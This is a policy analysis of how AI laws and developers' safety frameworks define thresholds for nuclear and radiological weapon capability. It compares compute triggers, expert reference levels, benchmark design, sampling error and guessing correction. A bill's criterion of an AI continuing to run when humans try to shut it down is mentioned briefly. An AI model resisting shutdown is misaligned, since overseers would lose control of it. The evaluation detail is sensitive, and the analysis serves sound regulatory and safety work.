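Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote on amendments would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

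The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version described in a summary that Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress passed that version and kept the July definition, a developer might have to meet both California's nuclear standard, which is based on expertise, and the federal one, which is based on what is public.

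The FRONTIER Act, Warner's bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. Warner's bill may have better prospects than before, since Crowell & Moring mention him as a possible chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. But President Trump opposes measures that could slow the industry, and lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas of a law by 4 December, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

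### The texts compared

The table gives each text's position in early December 2026. "Measure" means a measure of dangerous capability, not of compute.

| Text and status | Trigger for coverage | Domains named | Assumed user | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), rescinded January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> on mainly biological data | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | Non-expert | None in use | Report training and safety-test results |
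| Romney bill, S.5616 (2024), lapsed | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and general-purpose or built for a hazardous domain | CBRN, cyber | "A person" | Government-designed test against baseline risk | Review of up to 90 days; possible ban on release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025), not passed | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Weaponisation, loss of control, critical infrastructure and others | Foreign adversaries and terrorist groups | Tests left to the Energy Department | Mandatory testing with no pass mark |
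| California SB 53 (2025), in force | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | CBRN, autonomous crime and cyberattack, loss of control | None | Developer's own thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (2025), effective January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | None | Developer's own thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents |
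| EU AI Act (2024), in force, with voluntary Code of Practice (2025) | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or Commission designation | In the Code: CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious actors | Developer's own risk tiers | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026), under revision | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; duties rise with revenue and spending | CBRN, cyber, autonomous crime, loss of control | None | Developer's thresholds and auditors' methods | Framework and audits; possible emergency suspension |
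| Warner bill, S.5061 (2026), not passed | High performance at tasks posing serious risk | None by name | None | Evaluations left to an expert board | NSA access 21 days before release |

### How far size decides

Two hypothetical models illustrate what these triggers cover. A start-up trains the first with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mostly on nuclear engineering texts, and it solves weapons-related problems better than most specialists. A large company trains the second with 10<sup>27</sup> operations but removes nuclear literature from the training data, and the model does badly on the same problems.

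Every compute threshold in the table covers the second model but not the first. The EU's designation route probably doesn't cover the first either, because that model is neither general-purpose nor among the most advanced overall. Warner's bill would cover the first model, and it might cover the second for some other ability, such as hacking.

A start-up could also download a large open model and fine-tune it on nuclear texts. The FRONTIER Act seems to count the original training along with the fine-tuning, so the result could be a frontier model. The start-up's main duty before release would be to publish a report on the model. Without $1 billion in AI spending, it would not have to publish a risk framework or hire an auditor. This size test protects small companies from costs they can't afford, but it also exempts those whose models are dangerous.

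Seven of the eight texts use size to decide which models they cover, though the EU's designation power and the unused definition in Biden's order are partial exceptions. None of the eight gives a numerical level of nuclear or radiological ability. But the Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills both required a test, and Romney's specified what the test should compare.

Triggers based on size are easier to apply because a company knows its revenue and compute before it tests a model. Under Warner's bill, a company would have to estimate its model's dangerous abilities to find out whether it had to give the NSA access. King & Spalding therefore advises developers to be ready to document why they think a model is or isn't covered. A capability trigger needs a quick first test that developers can run themselves, and Warner's bill doesn't provide one.

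The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, shows that Congress can write capability triggers. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. The criteria don't include scores either, but they identify the abilities at issue, as a trigger for nuclear knowledge could.

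### The objection that no agreed measures exist

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, objects to capability triggers because there are no agreed measures of CBRN capability. Compute, by contrast, is a number that two parties can check. If a law instead covered any model with "serious nuclear weapons capability", the developer and the government could run different tests and reach opposite conclusions, and a court would have no standard for choosing between them. Companies could not plan, and the government might intervene arbitrarily. Warner himself makes a similar complaint in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), which criticises the administration's opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security.

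A legislature should not write a test score into law today, because any particular set of questions could leak or become too easy within a year. But laws that use compute to decide which developers they cover still depend on a measure of what models can do. Once SB 53 covers a developer, the developer has to decide whether its model could give expert-level help with a weapon, so the company has to find that measure instead of the government.

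A statute can also assign measurement to an expert body, which can change the test without new legislation. The Romney bill gave its office one year to design an evaluation. Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. The Board would develop a process for deciding which capabilities count as high performance at dangerous tasks, and would periodically reassess its evaluations. Its members would come from government, AI developers and outside the industry, with conflict-of-interest rules and Top Secret security clearances.

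As drafted, this delegation has gaps. Officials would have to set up the Board within 90 days, but the Board would have no deadline for producing evaluations. The definition of a frontier model doesn't refer to the Board's work, so developers might have to comply before anyone had defined high performance. The bill gives the Treasury a seat but doesn't guarantee one to the Energy Department or NNSA. It also bases access to secrets on the order for ordinary classified information, but Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design, comes under the Atomic Energy Act. Members cleared to read intelligence on cyberattacks might still be unable to see the facts they need to judge a model's nuclear answers.

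Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations applying for a licence as verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and metrics. The Commerce Department would decide whether these were adequate, with advice from expert panels on particular risks. This could produce useful competition between methods, but two licensed verifiers could also reach different verdicts on the same model, which Raman and colleagues want a threshold to prevent. Each very large developer would choose and pay its verifier, so it would have some reason to pick one with an easier test, although the department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

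Delegation therefore answers the objection only if the law gives the expert body clear instructions and the access it needs. A legislature can't sensibly set the test questions or the failing score, but it can name the domain, the assumed user and the comparison, set a deadline, and give the body access to nuclear specialists and secrets. Romney's bill did the most of this. It named the hazards, the deadline and the agencies, and required a comparison with what a person could do unaided. But it didn't specify how skilled that person was, and the score at which a model fails depends heavily on that skill level.

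## How expert is too expert?

A threshold can refer to human skill in two ways. Evaluators can compare the model's performance with a person's, so that a model counts as dangerous once it answers weapons questions as well as a nuclear engineer. Or they can measure uplift, which is how much the model helps a particular kind of person, such as a physics student. "Expert-level assistance", the phrase in California's SB 53, could mean either answers as good as an expert's or help that lets a novice do an expert's job.

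Whether an evaluation compares a model with experts or measures its help to novices can change the verdict. Suppose one model solves hard problems in nuclear engineering but answers in a few lines of equations that only a specialist can follow. It performs like an expert but may be no use to a novice. Another model makes mistakes on hard problems but explains the basics step by step and identifies the user's misunderstandings. That model might help a novice a great deal, even though it would fail a comparison with experts.

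Models have already beaten specialists on some biology tests, but it is hard to tell what this means for amateurs. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk but a high score as ambiguous. It gives special weight to a virology test because the questions are difficult and concern tacit knowledge. Comparing models with experts is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, so the comparison is better suited to triggering an evaluation than an intervention.

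### From one course to a team of specialists

The table draws on the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues and on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 5. Both sources use several levels of human expertise. Some levels describe the person the model helps, and others set a standard for the model's own work.

| Reference level | Who uses it, and how | What it would catch | What it would miss |
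|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant course | Gupta and colleagues, as the minimum training for most participants | A model that can guide a near-beginner | A model whose answers only a trained person can use |
| Undergraduate degree | Anthropic, as the person helped to make a known chemical or biological weapon | A model that makes many technically literate people dangerous | Help to people who already work in the field |
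| Doctoral student or teaching assistant | Gupta and colleagues, as "near expert" instruction | A model that can teach advanced courses | A model that teaches badly but can solve a specialist's problem |
| PhD holder | Gupta and colleagues, as "expert-level" instruction | A model that explains research-level science clearly | A model with narrow knowledge of one dangerous step |
| Practising specialist | Anthropic, as the world-leading recruit whom the model could replace | A model that makes up for a shortage of rare talent | A model that gives ordinary help to large numbers of novices |
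| Specialist team | Anthropic, as the standard for automated research | A model that could do much of a weapons programme's research | A model that only matches one leading specialist |

These levels don't form a simple scale of danger. Raising the level generally means fewer models qualify if it describes the model's own performance. But if it describes the person being helped, a model can be useful to a specialist and useless to a student, or the other way round. A regulator who tests a model only with students may therefore miss the help it could give a state's engineers.

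### Students and graduates

Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum for participants' training. In the chemical, biological and radiological arms, participants had passed at least one relevant college course, but none had finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded people with no training because such people could not turn a model's guidance into action. They excluded better-trained people because, they argue, those people can already plan an attack without a model, and including them would make it hard to separate their skill from the model's help.

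The argument for a minimum level of expertise is sound, but the argument for a maximum is weaker. The study had control groups without the model, and a control group of graduates would have shown what graduates can do unaided. It is also implausible that everyone with more than the permitted two courses already knows enough about nuclear weapons, since Gupta and colleagues note that entry-level nuclear physics gives little background in weapons design. The limit did little harm in a smuggling scenario, where physics hardly matters, but a study of weapons design would need participants with far more training.

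They also justify leaving experts out on the grounds that most developers' policies are about people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. That may be right for chemical and biological weapons, but it is a poor reason to leave experts out of a nuclear test if the main concern is a state's engineers.

Anthropic's lower threshold starts at about the highest level of expertise allowed in the Amazon study. It covers models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A chemistry graduate is a typical user under that threshold but was too qualified for the study's chemical arm. If a model helped graduates but not first-year students, Anthropic could decide it had crossed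 the threshold even though a study designed like Amazon's found no benefit.

A degree is a loose measure of expertise. A software engineer and a nuclear engineer both have technical degrees, but the software engineer would need much more help with a radiological weapon. A regulator who adopts the undergraduate level should therefore name the subject of the degree.

An undergraduate-level threshold for the model's own performance would be far too low. When Anthropic worked with NNSA on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, it warned that an over-cautious system might refuse to help with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Any model that helps well with such coursework has undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject, so this threshold would cover most useful models.

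### Doctorates and rare specialists

Gupta and colleagues define expert-level instruction as comparable to that of an educator with a relevant PhD and experience teaching complex technical subjects to non-experts. They rank a doctoral student one step lower. But they accepted people at an advanced stage of a PhD as specialists to grade the attack plans, so the study used two definitions of "expert", and some graders may have been judging whether a model had passed a level they had not reached themselves. Their grades may still be sound, because recognising a good explanation is easier than giving one.

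Anthropic's upper threshold concerns expertise much rarer than a PhD. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the upper one.

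Testing against world-leading specialists is difficult because there are so few of them. For one test of Sonnet 5, Anthropic used a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences that 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology had done. They are a demanding comparison, but success in that job market doesn't make someone one of the few who could design a new weapon. In a LessWrong review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Sonnet 5, on the grounds that the model was less capable than others it had already assessed.

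A threshold based on replacing a specialist can also miss a model that helps existing specialists work faster. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much Sonnet 5 might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. MCNAIR describes the company's assessment as covering both acceleration and replacement, but the threshold's wording covers only replacement. Acceleration may matter more for nuclear weapons, because a government with a civilian nuclear industry already employs many of the scientists it would need.

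Anthropic's highest human standard is a large, top-tier research team. The company has a separate threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate such a team's work in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Its examples include energy and weapons development. A model that could run a nuclear weapons laboratory's research would presumably qualify, though Anthropic doesn't mention nuclear weapons when describing this threshold. A nuclear threshold this high would give a government very little warning, since a model could probably help a weapons programme long before it could do a whole team's work.

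### How developers word their thresholds

Most of the large developers have published policies specifying which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies. Gupta and colleagues compared the wording used by Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The table combines their comparison with the companies' own statements for four of the five.

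| Developer | Person whom the model would help | Nuclear and radiological threats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | Included |
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic technical background, or a well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist | Absent from the main policy, but included in a separate compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker described by resources, up to "medium resourced" | Included |
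| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | A research category with no threshold |

Of the five CBRN thresholds, only Amazon's explicitly requires reliability. The model must enable the user to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so an occasional success might not be enough. This makes the test more rigorous, but the threshold may be too high, because an attacker with a nuclear or radiological weapon needs to succeed only once.

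Google DeepMind's wording refers to an attacker's resources, which are different from expertise. A physicist acting alone might have no budget, and a group with a moderate budget could hire a physicist. A government using this standard would still have to decide how much knowledge to assume the attackers have before it could design a test.

Meta measures uplift against textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Raman and colleagues' warning about comparisons with existing models applies here, because Meta could tolerate more and more help over the years without changing the user it assumes.

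These policies are vague in other ways too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve developers on 65 criteria, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on subjective words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. "Expert" and "novice" are equally subjective unless the policy specifies what training and experience each term implies.

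Anthropic's main policy used to apply the basic-technical-background standard to all four CBRN domains, including nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research, but has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons.

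Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is meant to focus on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and separate documents deal with any further legal duties. Nuclear and radiological threats therefore appear in the framework Anthropic published under California law. A reader who consulted only the main policy could easily conclude that the company doesn't assess nuclear risk.

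The upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons also changed. In February 2026 it concerned moderately resourced attackers, including "expert-backed teams". In May Anthropic revised it to more closely match the threat it was worried about, and by June it concerned teams that lacked a rare specialist. A team that already had its specialist fits this later wording poorly, though it fit the February wording well.

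### Known and novel weapons

The "high" level quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers two cases, a specialist with a novel threat and a less expert user with a known one. A model presumably reaches this level by helping either user, so a government would have little idea what to do from the rating alone. If the model helps people with a general education, stronger filters on the public version could keep the dangerous answers from most of them. If it helps specialists, the same filters would obstruct many legitimate researchers, and checking users' identities might work better.

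The pairing suits biology, where a new pathogen could be worse than any that exists, but not nuclear weapons, which states have been able to build since 1945. A country building its first bomb today would be making a known weapon, but it would still need highly trained engineers. Read literally, the level leaves out a specialist working on a known weapon, which is probably the most important nuclear case.

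Anthropic's current thresholds would leave the same gap if a regulator copied them for nuclear risk. The lower one applies to users with a basic technical background, and the upper one applies to novel weapons. Neither would cover a state's nuclear engineers, who have more than a basic background but would not be building a novel weapon. Anthropic's March 2025 threshold for state programmes did cover them, so it would be a better model for a nuclear rule than its replacement.

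### Who counts as a nuclear expert?

A regulator who wants to compare a model with nuclear experts must decide who counts as an expert. The obvious criterion, a doctorate in nuclear engineering, doesn't guarantee knowledge of weapons design, because the degree can be entirely about reactors, fuel or radiation protection. Learning the secret parts of weapons design also requires a security clearance. A model could match someone with this degree on everything in the open literature and still know little about weapons. Another model might do badly on reactor questions but well on the few that matter for building a weapon.

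The Amazon study defined "expert" broadly. A technical grader in the nuclear arm could have a doctorate or be close to finishing one, have specific expertise in CBRN weapons, or have spent decades in technical jobs at a nuclear reactor. These graders might all agree on a question about reactor physics, but a former weapons scientist might reject an answer about weapons that a reactor engineer found convincing. A regulator using such a panel would need to publish how many members had weapons experience, because the standard an answer must meet depends on that number.

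A single expert also falls far short of a weapons programme, since few people know more than one or two stages of production well. Planning an attack takes different skills. Gupta and colleagues recruited a separate group of operational experts, with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or law enforcement, to judge whether security forces would stop a plot. They note that operational help matters more than technical help in a nuclear smuggling scenario. A model as good as the world's best nuclear physicist might therefore be of little use to a smuggler.

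Because specialists know some subfields better than others, whether a model exceeds the expert baseline can also depend on whether that baseline is an individual or a team. Suppose a test has four equally weighted subfields and is taken by four specialists, one from each. Each specialist scores 90% in their own subfield and 40% in the other three, for an average of 52.5%. A model that scores 60% in all four subfields beats every specialist on the test as a whole, but trails each of them by 30 percentage points in that person's own subfield. If the specialists worked as a team and each answered the questions in their own subfield, they would score 90%, well above the model.

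Both results are correct, but they matter to different attackers. A small group with no specialists might benefit most from a model that is adequate in every subfield. A state programme that is short of one kind of specialist would care only about the model's score in that specialist's subfield. A regulator worried about both should report scores by subfield and set a cut-off for each important one, because an average could hide subfields where the model is harmlessly weak or dangerously strong.

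Teaching a novice is a separate skill from answering an examiner, who asks a clear question and has a correct answer to check against. A novice may not know what to ask, or may leave out the detail that explains why something failed. Gupta and colleagues' definition of expert instruction accounts for this by requiring experience teaching non-experts. But a threshold based only on teaching quality would miss a model that knows a great deal and explains it badly, and a trained user could still exploit such a model.

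Because "expert" can be defined in so many ways, a regulator could easily set the threshold too high. Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates. For reference levels, this would mean starting a full evaluation somewhat below the level that causes concern. For example, a government worried about models that match practising specialists might evaluate those that match doctoral students.

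### Licences and examinations

None of the developers' thresholds compared above uses a professional licence or a reactor-operator examination. A licence might seem to solve some of these problems, because an independent body has already decided what a competent person must know and set the pass mark. Gupta and colleagues come closest, since they accepted graders with long careers at reactors, but this measures experience and is not a test a model could take.

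An examination for reactor operators would be a poor measure of weapons knowledge, because it is meant to test whether someone can run a plant safely and respond properly when something goes wrong. A model could pass without knowing anything useful about nuclear explosives, and an experienced weapons scientist could fail. It would be more relevant to a model's understanding of nuclear plants as targets, but a pass would still be weak evidence that the model could plan an attack.

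Qualifications in radiation protection are a closer match for radiological threats. People who hold them know how to handle radioactive sources and estimate doses, which a novice with a stolen source probably would not. But many hospitals and industrial firms need staff with the same training, so a model that met the standard would also have many legitimate uses. Passing a qualifying exam might justify closer scrutiny of a model, but it would be a weak reason to restrict it.

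## What do question tests of hazardous knowledge show?

Licences and professional examinations measure the wrong things, so evaluators write their own tests of hazardous knowledge, usually benchmarks that they can give to one model after another. A benchmark score can show that a model matches experts only if experts have taken the same test. OpenAI's tests of nuclear knowledge and the two main public nuclear benchmarks have no published expert scores. Several biology tests do, so they are a better guide to how a test of nuclear knowledge should work.

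### Building an expert baseline

To build a benchmark with an expert baseline, specialists write the questions and answers. Other specialists check that each question has a single defensible answer and that nobody can find it just by ruling out obviously wrong options. A separate group who haven't seen the questions then takes the test, under fixed rules about time and internet access. The evaluators give the model the same questions and compare its score with the human scores.

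OpenAI collected human scores in this way for a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a published set, and removed the options so that models had to write their own answers. Each question describes a common biology procedure containing a serious mistake and the failed result, then asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, gives their median score as 42% and their "consensus" score, presumably from pooling their answers, as 54%. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 18%.

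With only 19 experts, each one accounts for about five percentile points. A claim that a model beat 90% of them would depend on how the top two happened to score.

OpenAI also created a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of its questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. The 80th percentile score for people with PhDs was 63%, and the consensus score was 80%. GPT-4.5 scored 72%, which was higher than at least four in five of the individuals but lower than the consensus. Anyone setting a threshold at "the expert baseline" would have to specify which of these scores they meant.

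### OpenAI's nuclear tests

OpenAI tested o1, a model it released in December 2024 that reasons at length before answering, on two sets of multiple-choice nuclear questions. It used the same sets for its next few models. The larger set, "contextual nuclear knowledge", has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with a focus on subjects relevant to preventing the spread of weapons, such as enrichment, detection and the theft of material. The smaller set has 87 questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, and calculation. Its topics include sabotage of nuclear facilities and illicit acquisition of radioactive sources. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and research fellow at MIT, wrote both sets.

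OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep Research System Card* compare later models with o1 on these questions. The o1 scores in the table are estimates based on those comparisons. Deep research is a tool that browses the web and writes reports.

| Model | 222 contextual questions | 87 expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | About 74% | At most 74% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Roughly the same as o1 | About 10% worse than o1 |
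| Deep research (February 2025) | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Roughly the same as o3-mini | 9 points above the older GPT-4o |

These results don't show whether 74% is a good score for a nuclear specialist, because the system cards give no human score for either test. The word "expert" in the smaller test's name describes how hard its author thought the questions were. The models would already have passed an expert-level threshold if practising nuclear engineers averaged 60%, but would be far short of it if the engineers averaged 95%.

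OpenAI concluded that none of the three later models could meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. It stressed that it had used no classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Energy Department. OpenAI's conclusion can't have rested on the question tests alone, because it had not set a failing score for them.

For o3-mini, OpenAI also had ten radiological and nuclear specialists hold 123 conversations with a version of the model that had no refusal training, to look for ways it could help create a weapon. They rated 61 conversations low risk, 54 medium and 8 high. Other experts reviewed the 8 high ratings and lowered all of them. Conversations can reveal help that a multiple-choice question would miss, because the specialist can follow up or describe a problem. But the revised ratings show that qualified people can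 disagree about how dangerous the same answer is. A test with fixed answers avoids that disagreement once its writers have agreed on the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting these tests soon afterwards. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, was the first under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, which had made nuclear risk a research category. The card's weapons tests cover only biology and chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing the strength of existing controls on the spread of weapons. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an overview of developers' tests, lists some that cover all four CBRN domains.

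### Public nuclear benchmarks

Researchers at two US Energy Department laboratories have published two nuclear benchmarks to test whether models are reliable enough for scientific work. For *NuclearQA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) had specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write 100 new questions instead of adapting existing exams. The researchers rejected automatically generated questions as too poor. The specialists rated 31 questions easy, 33 medium and 36 hard. Three-quarters can be answered in a few words, and the rest need an explanation.

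A specialist graded every answer on a five-point scale, from nonsense to correct. Acharya and colleagues chose human graders because automatic scoring can give credit for serious mistakes. For example, if a question asks for the symbol for helium (He), a program that compares letters would give half marks for "H", the symbol for hydrogen.

The choice of measure changed which model came first. Meta's Llama 2 gave the most fully correct answers, 27 out of 100. Google's Flan-T5 gave only 13, but its average grade was higher, 3.09 against Llama 2's 2.90, because half its answers were wrong but on the right subject. The average might be useful to someone choosing a model to improve, but a regulator should usually prefer the number of correct answers, since a wrong answer on the right subject is little help to an attacker. All four models in the study were small even for 2023, so the scores are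 mainly of historical interest.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, although on different questions. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Alamos National Laboratory benchmark of 1,239 questions, of which 750 are yes-or-no, 206 need a number and 283 need a short phrase. Nearly all the material comes from one nuclear engineering textbook. Specialists wrote some of the yes-or-no questions, the numerical ones come from the book's exercises, and an older language model generated the rest, which people filtered. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference answer, and another language model marks the short phrases.

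| Model | Yes or no | Numerical | Short phrase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

Anyone can download and run the model with the highest overall score, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Restricting access to company chatbots would therefore not limit access to textbook nuclear knowledge, which is another reason not to set a threshold at that level. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the model would answer questions specific to weapons.

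Mistral 7B scored 38% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, so it probably often failed to answer in the required format. A regulator who took 38% as a measure of knowledge would underestimate what the model knows. Scores can also be misleadingly low for other reasons.

### WMDP and the virology tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, but none on nuclear topics. A WMDP score therefore doesn't measure a model's nuclear or radiological knowledge. WMDP is still a useful template for a nuclear benchmark because it is large and has expert scores for comparison.

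OpenAI tests its models on 1,520 of the biology questions. By February 2025, o1 and o3-mini had scored 86% and deep research had scored 90%, far above the 60.5% expert baseline that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses for biology.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI uses 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which require models to interpret images as well as text. Humans average 40% on OpenAI's version. Every model in OpenAI's comparisons scored higher, including the older GPT-4o, and the highest score by February 2025 was 62%, from OpenAI's deep research model without its safeguards. In August 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

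Other biology tests suggest that models had not overtaken biologists by early 2025, although the previous results might imply that they had. The table compares GPT-4.5's scores on five of these other tests with human scores, which come from OpenAI except for WMDP's.

| Test | Form | Human score | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,520 multiple-choice questions | 60.5% (experts) | 85% |
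| SecureBio virology | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | 56% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | 72% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 short-answer questions on laboratory procedures | 38.4% (experts) | 29% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 written answers | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 18% |

GPT-4.5 scored 24 points above the experts on the first test and 24 points below their median on the last. The form of the test seems to matter, since the model did well when it could choose from a list and badly when it had to find the fault itself. But the tests also cover different material, so form can't be the whole explanation. A rule that covers models "above the expert baseline in biology" could include or exclude GPT-4.5, depending on which test is used. A nuclear rule would have the same problem unless it named the test. OpenAI's two nuclear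 tests are both multiple choice, the form on which GPT-4.5 did best in biology.

### Sampling error

A test includes only some of the possible questions, so a model's score depends partly on which ones it includes. If the questions are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points with 87 questions and 6.0 with 222.

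Suppose nuclear specialists average 65% (an invented figure) on each of OpenAI's two tests, and a government decides to evaluate any model that scores higher than the specialists. A model scores 70% on both tests. Whether it meets the threshold depends on how the rule treats the margin of error.

| Rule | 87 questions | 222 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Range for a score of 70% | 60.4% to 79.6% | 64.0% to 76.0% |
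| The score itself must exceed 65% | Met | Met |
| The whole range must exceed 65% | Not met | Not met |
| The top of the range must reach 65% | Met by any score above about 55% | Met by any score above about 59% |

The strictest standard of proof, which requires the whole range to be above 65%, would not flag this model on either test. A 70% score would meet that standard only if the test had about 323 questions or more. The most cautious rule would flag the model, but on the shorter test it would also flag models scoring ten points below the experts. Flagging those models is acceptable if it only triggers an evaluation, but would be hard to justify if it blocked a release.

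The expert average is uncertain too. If it came from 20 specialists whose scores had a standard deviation of ten points, its margin of error would be more than four points. Giving the specialists and the model the same questions helps, because an unusually hard set will tend to lower everyone's scores. Evaluators can then compare results question by question, and may get a narrower range for the difference between the model and the experts than the separate margins suggest.

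Published error figures often leave out this uncertainty. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same questions, and warns that this can understate the uncertainty for very small sets of questions. Yuchi and colleagues ran each model three times and give GPT-5.4's numerical score a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the 206 questions as a sample would roughly double that, to about 3.1 points. The overall scores of the top three models in their study are too close to rank with any confidence.

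Sampling error is much larger when a regulator looks at subfields separately, which a rule about particular stages of weapons work would require. OpenAI groups its 87 expert questions into nine topics, an average of fewer than ten each. With ten questions, the margin of error for a score of 70% is 28 points. Such a test might show that a model is strong overall, but it could hardly show whether its strength is in sabotage or enrichment.

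### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model gets some questions right by luck. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 60% of them without guessing and guesses blindly at the others will get a quarter of those right, and score 70%. To estimate the share a model can answer without guessing, evaluators subtract the 25% expected from pure guessing from its score and divide by the remaining 75%, which turns 70% into 60%.

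This correction can reverse the result if evaluators apply it to only one of the two scores. The model's corrected 60% is below the experts' uncorrected 65%, so the model would seem to have missed the threshold. But the experts could guess too, and the same correction lowers their score to 53.3%, which leaves the model ahead. The correction also increases the margins of error by a third, to 12.8 points on the shorter test and 8.0 on the longer one.

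A rule must therefore specify whether its cut-off is a raw or a corrected score. The corrected score is only an estimate, because the correction assumes blind guessing, but people and models can often rule out an option or two. The correction lowers scores more on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.2's score on the yes-or-no part of NuclearQAv2 falls from 80% to 60%, which makes its knowledge of textbook facts look weaker.

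### Saturation and leaked questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Nearly every new model will meet a threshold set on a saturated benchmark. WMDP's biology questions were close to saturation by early 2025, when OpenAI's recent models all scored between 83% and 90%. OpenAI also described its test of long written answers about biological threats as reaching saturation.

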